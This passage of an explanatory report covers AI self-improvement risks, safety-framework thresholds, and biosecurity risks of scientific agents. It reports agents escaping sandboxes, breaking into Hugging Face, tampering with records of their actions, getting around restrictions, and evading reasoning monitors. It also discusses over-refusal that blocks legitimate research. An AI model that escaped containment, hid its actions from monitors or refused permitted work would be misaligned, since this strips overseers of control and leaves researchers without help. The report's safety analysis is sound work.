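Training data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Models can generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but progress in biology may have to wait for experiments.

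People may also slow research down if AI can't do some part of it, as the earlier bottleneck calculation showed. By Tadepalli's optimistic estimate, if AI can do every task up to some length, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the work that people still do. But length is a poor guide to difficulty for some of the most important work, such as choosing the next experiment.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways an acceleration could begin and then stall or stay narrow. AI might improve only some parts of model training, so the other parts soon limit the gains. Or AI might quickly get better at improving AI, and at other work a computer can check, while its business advice or laboratory skills improve slowly.

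Some philosophers are sceptical on more general grounds. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) surveys critics, including David Thorstad, who argue that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on weakly supported assumptions about accelerating growth, or about how much extra intelligence would achieve in practice. They are right that Good's argument doesn't establish its conclusion. The recent estimates don't establish it either, but they also don't support confidence that progress will stay gradual. METR researchers who worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examined a similar list of bottlenecks, found none of the evidence overwhelming, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

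### Why speed is a safety risk

Fast progress is dangerous when safety work can't keep up. In the earlier example, a company releases a model every twelve months and needs ten months to fix its worst faults. If AI makes capabilities research three times as fast and safety research twice as fast, a new model arrives every four months and each needs five months of fixes. The safety team, which had two months to spare, now falls a month further behind with every release.

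Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up AI development more than it speeds up safety research, a company's own deliberations or society's response. Larger jumps between models would also leave fewer chances to learn from a moderately powerful AI before a very powerful one exists.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), notes in *An Alien Mind* that alignment has usually advanced together with AI generally, which gives some reason for optimism. For instance, developers could monitor a model's written reasoning only once they had built models that reason in writing. But Pachocki doesn't assume that alignment will keep pace, and many of the hardest alignment problems are fuzzy tasks.

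As people do less of the research, they may lose the skills and opportunities to notice its flaws. They would then depend on AI to check AI, which risks the mistaken safety assessments described earlier. Monitoring is also getting harder. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, partly because newer models can manipulate that reasoning and do more without writing anything down.

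A recent incident shows how control of AI agents can fail. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests that each was supposed to complete in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through an improvised message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Agents that run a company's research would have access to far more than these agents had.

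A flaw in one model could also pass to its successors. A misaligned AI might cause this on purpose, but Anthropic warns that the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could also become more frequent and less understood as models build new models. If a model deceived its users in 0.1% of sessions and the rate grew by half with each generation, it would reach nearly 6% after ten generations. People would have ten years to notice the trend if a new generation were released every year, but only ten months if one were released every month.

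Faster progress could also concentrate power. If progress were ten times faster, a company's three-month lead over its closest rival, which is small today, would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who expected this might attack first. If AI also did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

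Some of these dangers may develop more slowly than AI does. Even very capable AI would need time to run experiments and build supply chains, and the leader could lose some of its advantage if its ideas leak or spread to competitors. But the effects on monitoring and successor models would begin inside AI companies, where these delays matter least.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI expect

Anthropic described three possible futures in June 2026.

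1. Progress stalls, perhaps because AI never acquires good research judgement or because chips and electricity run short. Today's models would still change the economy as more people used them. Anthropic considers this unlikely.
2. AI does most of the work of AI development, while people continue to set directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks this is where current trends lead.
3. AI designs and builds its own successors, and the pace depends mainly on computing power. Anthropic says it is least certain how alignment would turn out in this case. Aligned models might solve problems that people couldn't, or small flaws might compound until people lost control.

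OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher, but it says that "rapid RSI" (recursive self-improvement) is not necessarily something to pursue. It also says it doesn't know how to get "all the way to aligned, full RSI" safely. Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

Both companies are still building what they warn about. Pachocki's strongest reason for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because it answers powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument makes more sense if a company expects its rivals to continue regardless, but every leading company can use this argument.

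### The thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies have published frameworks that specify which capabilities should trigger extra precautions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its threshold for AI research at the point where AI compresses two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 defines the threshold more clearly. The two readings differ greatly because, by the estimates described earlier, researchers might have to become five to 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress.

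OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set two thresholds in the 2025 versions of their frameworks.

| Company | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | Additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI fully automates AI research, or a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024 | A halt to development until adequate safeguards are defined |
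| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | Still stronger security |

Security makes it harder for outsiders to steal a model, but it does little to slow a company moving too fast. Only OpenAI's "Critical" threshold calls for a halt.

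Anthropic may be close to its own threshold. Its August 2026 Risk Report covers the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Webull reports that Anthropic said in the report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement. It rated the risk from automated research as low and said its models had not reached the threshold.

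In February, Anthropic rated the risk as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported that rating. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate by October, with a confidence interval that includes a doubling. METR may have used a different starting point from the policy's, so the estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold, but it does show how hard it is to tell.

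A threshold based on the pace of progress also triggers late, because a company needs several months of data to be confident that progress has doubled, and by then the faster research has already produced new models. Earlier warning signs would help, such as the share of research decisions that AI makes or how often monitors miss misbehaviour planted to test them.

### Proposals to slow down

Anthropic says that having time to deal with AI's effects would probably be good, and that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A pause would require several companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. They would also need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. A company that secretly continued could take the lead, and verification is difficult because a training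 run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change who leads. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Anthropic was right to issue a warning but understated both the danger and the obstacles to controlling it.

Other proposals stop short of a full pause. Ord mentions limits on how much a model's capabilities may rise each month, and compulsory pauses at set capability levels. Pachocki wants governments to make safety standards a condition of further development, with outside auditors to enforce them, and hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily until such standards exist. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, and suggest that independent evaluators test models before companies use them internally. Testing at that stage is important because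 a model can speed up research for months before the public hears of it. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

Reporting and internal testing are the easiest of these measures to defend, because they would be useful whether or not an intelligence explosion is possible. A limit on the pace of progress would do much more harm if the sceptics are right, and it would require a reliable measure of capability, which nobody has yet.

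Another difficulty is that restricting only the most dangerous model may make research safer without slowing it much. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it strengthened its security and monitoring. It now uses an extra 20% of computing power for safety monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In August, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra further because of evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for the same kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models.

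## Does automating science make deliberate harm or accidents more likely?

The danger from faster AI research arises mainly inside a few companies. But many people, including some who want to hurt others, can use research agents. An agent that controls a robot or searches the web can also cause harm its user never intended.

AI has made it much easier for novices to get expert knowledge of biology. In the largest trial so far, models from mid-2025 did little to help novices finish laboratory work, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Newer models give better advice, and automated laboratories may reduce the need for manual skill. Agents have also broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Several safeguards look sensible, but there is little good evidence on how well they work.

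### Intent, field and effect

*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) classifies the risks of scientific agents by the user's intent, the agent's scientific field, and the agent's effects on the outside world. A user who means no harm might ask for a cheap weedkiller and get a recipe that also produces a toxic gas. The field matters because a chemistry agent might start a fire, while an agent that analyses medical data might leak patients' records. Waste from an automated laboratory could poison a nearby stream even if nobody in the building is hurt.

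These distinctions help in choosing safeguards. Checking the user's identity would not prevent the weedkiller accident, because the user is honest. A gas alarm would help whether or not the user meant harm, but it would do nothing about leaked records.

### Trials with novices in a laboratory

Explaining how to do an experiment is different from doing it, so researchers who want to know whether AI makes misuse easier have to measure how much it helps people do harmless tasks in a real laboratory.

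*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on five tasks, such as measuring small volumes of liquid and keeping cells alive. The tasks were harmless but used some of the skills needed to work with viruses. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

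Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Other results slightly favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% of people kept cells alive through the whole task, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have more than doubled the success rate or lowered it by about a quarter. The researchers decided on the pooled analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

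An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), randomly divided ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory into similar groups. It found no statistically significant difference between the groups, but with only ten people it could have detected only a very large effect.

### Why written tests give a different answer

AI looks much more capable on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

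Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices written and computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Ten novices alternated between working with and without AI, and the other 47 did one or the other. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that experts had taken, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

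| Task | Internet only | AI and internet | Estimated effect of AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 times the success rate (0.24–2.62) |
| Answering written and computer-based problems | About 5% | Over 17% | 4.16 times the odds of success (2.63–6.87) |

One reason for the gap is that experts write the test questions, so a question about dying cells already contains the relevant details in the right terms. A novice at the bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it to the model, and judge whether the reply makes sense. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

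Even on written problems, models working alone often did better than novices who used them. In a laboratory, novices must also carry out the manual steps correctly. Suppose an experiment needs one correct decision and three delicate manual steps, and a novice has a 50% chance of getting the decision right and a 40% chance of getting each manual step right. If AI raises the chance of a correct decision to 90%, the chance that the whole experiment works rises only from 3.2% to 5.8%.

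Bad advice also held the novices back. Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined one task that began with choosing materials, which needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 (21%) went on to succeed. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the manual stage may have been as high as 41%.

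Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial with current models could well find more uplift. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what it would mean if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated this result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused disease outbreak. This is only an estimate, but it makes sense that the risk would rise less than the skill, since most people who learn laboratory techniques don't want to hurt anyone.

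*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on people's inexperience to prevent misuse, because some kinds of misuse require only basic skills. The laboratory trial gives this warning some support, since more than half of the people without AI taught themselves to keep cells alive within eight weeks. Inexperience delays people, but a determined person can overcome some of it with practice.

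### Who gains most from agents and robots

*AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a 2026 position paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that AI scientist agents lower barriers more for some attackers than for others. Agents are good at planning long projects and running automated equipment, so they help most where such equipment already exists. The paper therefore treats well-funded groups outside government, and some threats to agriculture, as greater near-term concerns than a lone novice with a chatbot.

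An automated laboratory could make deliberate harm easier even for a group that could afford to hire a biologist instead. A biologist may refuse or call the police, and a group that needed fewer specialists would have fewer people to persuade and fewer who might expose it.

People with some training may also gain more from AI than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that experts could use AI to work in neighbouring fields they don't know well. Experts can ask better questions and spot bad answers. No published trials seem to have measured how much AI helps such people in a physical laboratory. This is a serious gap because they may reach dangerous abilities before novices do.

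Automated laboratories could also make deliberate harm easier by reducing the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into DNA experiments. The person making the request needs much less practical skill than usual.

For now, automated laboratories mostly shift the skilled work from the user to the staff. Staff built AutoDNA, prepared its ingredients, restocked it, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations did not involve living cells or animals, and they did not test whether novices could do dangerous work. An outsider who used such a laboratory would depend on its staff, who might notice a suspicious request. This protection weakens as laboratories need fewer staff, or if their owners intend harm.

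### Unsafe instructions and wrong readings

An agent may cause harm even when no one intends it. Tang and colleagues note that an agent may design a compound without considering whether it is toxic or unstable, or misuse a tool and set off a dangerous reaction.

*SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent with simulated versions of 30 scientific instruments, each with rules for safe use. Only 43% of the agent's actions followed the rules when the user meant no harm, and 6% did when the user gave malicious instructions. Adding a second AI to monitor instrument use raised these figures to 50% and 48%, so it helped mainly against malicious instructions and still left about half of the actions unsafe in both cases. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current agents would probably do better, but they may still not be safe enough.

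An agent can also make a mistake because it relies on a faulty instrument. Suppose the biologist's agent keeps her greenhouse at 25 °C, and a loose sensor starts to read 15 °C too low. The agent gets a reading of 10 °C and turns up the heating until the sensor reads 25 °C, by which point the greenhouse is at 40 °C. Every step looks reasonable in its log. In a chemistry laboratory, the same mistake might cause a fire.

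OpenAI's test of everyday laboratory readings and the colour-mixing trials with a hidden dispensing fault showed that current agents are not reliable enough to catch all such errors. A separate thermostat that cuts the power at 32 °C would save the seedlings even if the agent never noticed the problem. The thermostat needs its own sensor, because it would get the same 10 °C reading from the faulty one.

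### Agents that act outside their task

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains. OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks that the agents were working together to cheat, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).

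After OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of its own security tests and found three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests had left them connected to the internet, and the models mistook real computers for part of the exercise. They got in through common weaknesses such as poor passwords. Two of the three organisations didn't know until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data.

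Mistaking reality for a simulation doesn't explain every case. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in its own tests, and that agents built on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online.

These were tests of hacking skill, and Anthropic's models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, so ordinary research agents should cause far less trouble, though they sometimes overstep too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, with minimal effects, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access code. An agent searching the literature might get around a paywall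 in the same way, and its user would be responsible.

After the incidents, OpenAI briefly paused some training to improve its security, and Anthropic suspended security tests that might reach the public internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) then announced better containment and monitoring, and new practices for outside testers. It attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models, which reasoned their way into bad decisions and would do harm to finish a narrow task.

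Containment is the more dependable fix for now, because it doesn't require the model to behave well. Containment alone would not have been enough in the British tests, where the agents had permission to use the internet. Many research agents need that permission too, so their developers also have to limit what the agents may do online and monitor whether they stay within those limits.

### Refusals

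Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them. These safeguards stop some misuse, but they seem weaker in science than elsewhere. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models and found that nearly all did well at avoiding ordinary harmful content, such as hate speech, but did clearly worse on safety in scientific work. Some models gave away restricted knowledge when a request looked like an academic question. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

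*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that an agent's scaffolding can lead a model to give help it would otherwise refuse. A model given only one small step of a project may not recognise the project's purpose.

SafeScientist, a research system designed to be safer, uses AI monitors to check the request, the agents' discussion, the use of instruments and the finished paper. On 20 risky biology tasks, it scored 4.83 out of 5 for safety, compared with 2.45 for a version of The AI Scientist. But it refused 18 of the tasks, and each refusal automatically scored 5, so the two it accepted must have averaged about 3.3. A version without the filter that refuses requests accepted all 20 tasks and also averaged 3.3. That is 35% higher than the score for The AI Scientist, but the judge was GPT-4o, the same model that ran SafeScientist.

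The combined filter caught 87% of openly risky requests and between 54% and 100% of disguised ones, depending on the disguise. In two of the four kinds of task in Zhu and colleagues' collection, the user has no bad intent, but the work is dangerous to carry out or might have harmful results. Refusing these tasks prevents accidents, but it also blocks research that may only have needed better precautions.

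A filter meant to stop malicious requests can easily block more legitimate ones. Suppose a biology agent receives 10,000 requests, ten of them malicious, and its filter blocks 80% of the malicious requests and 1% of the others. The filter stops eight malicious requests and about 100 legitimate ones, and lets two malicious ones through. Developers could reduce the disruption to legitimate research by letting blocked scientists appeal to a person.

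Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer might deter attackers better than a refusal, because they would waste time on it instead of looking elsewhere. This seems a bad idea for a general research tool. The 100 legitimate users in the example would also get false answers without knowing it, and some might put them in papers or act on them in a laboratory.

### Checks on access, orders and physical steps

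A company can restrict its most capable models to people it has vetted, instead of judging each request. A scientist at a known institute could then get answers to questions that the public version refuses. But this shuts out some good researchers at small or little-known institutions, and it cannot control a model that anyone can download and modify.

Agents may also learn to recreate restricted tools. Some developers of specialised biology models publish only some details of how their models work, to protect their business or to prevent misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes ReproBAIT, a test of how well coding agents can rebuild such models from limited information. If agents become good at this, withholding details will offer less protection.

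Physical materials are harder to copy than software. Many biology projects need DNA made to order, so a supplier can check who the customer is and compare the order with a list of sequences of concern. These checks work regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* recommends stronger screening. The reasoning is good, but it is not evidence of how many dangerous orders screening catches, and one careless supplier can undermine the other suppliers' checks. Automated laboratories that take outside customers could make similar checks before running an experiment.

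Requiring a person to approve physical steps could prevent both misuse and accidents, but only if the person has time to consider each one. If an agent requests 500 approvals a day and each takes a minute, reviewing them is a full-time job, and the reviewer will probably start approving them without checking. It would be better for software to enforce simple limits on temperature and volume, and to ask a person only about new procedures, hazardous materials or a change of purpose. The reviewer also shouldn't rely on the agent's own summary, which may repeat the agent's mistakes.

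### The cost to research and the value for defence

Strict safeguards are inconvenient, and they also hinder work that makes people safer, because those who develop vaccines, tests and treatments need much of the same knowledge as an attacker. For example, OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to have GPT-5 improve a method of copying DNA. A better method saves time for anyone who works with DNA, including people who study how to stop an outbreak.

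Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They can use vetted models openly, buy the best equipment and share what they learn. But an agent that designs a vaccine in a week doesn't shorten the months of clinical trials and manufacturing that follow, so *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* is right to recommend better disease surveillance as well as AI-assisted responses. Detecting an outbreak earlier gives defenders more time, whether the outbreak was deliberate, accidental or natural.

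Safeguards also differ greatly in how much they burden honest users. Screening DNA orders affects only people who order DNA, and most of them would lose little by proving who they are. A model that refused every question about plant diseases would inconvenience thousands of honest biologists and farmers, while an attacker could look for another model. The refusals might stop the biologist with the tomatoes from finding out why her seedlings were dying.
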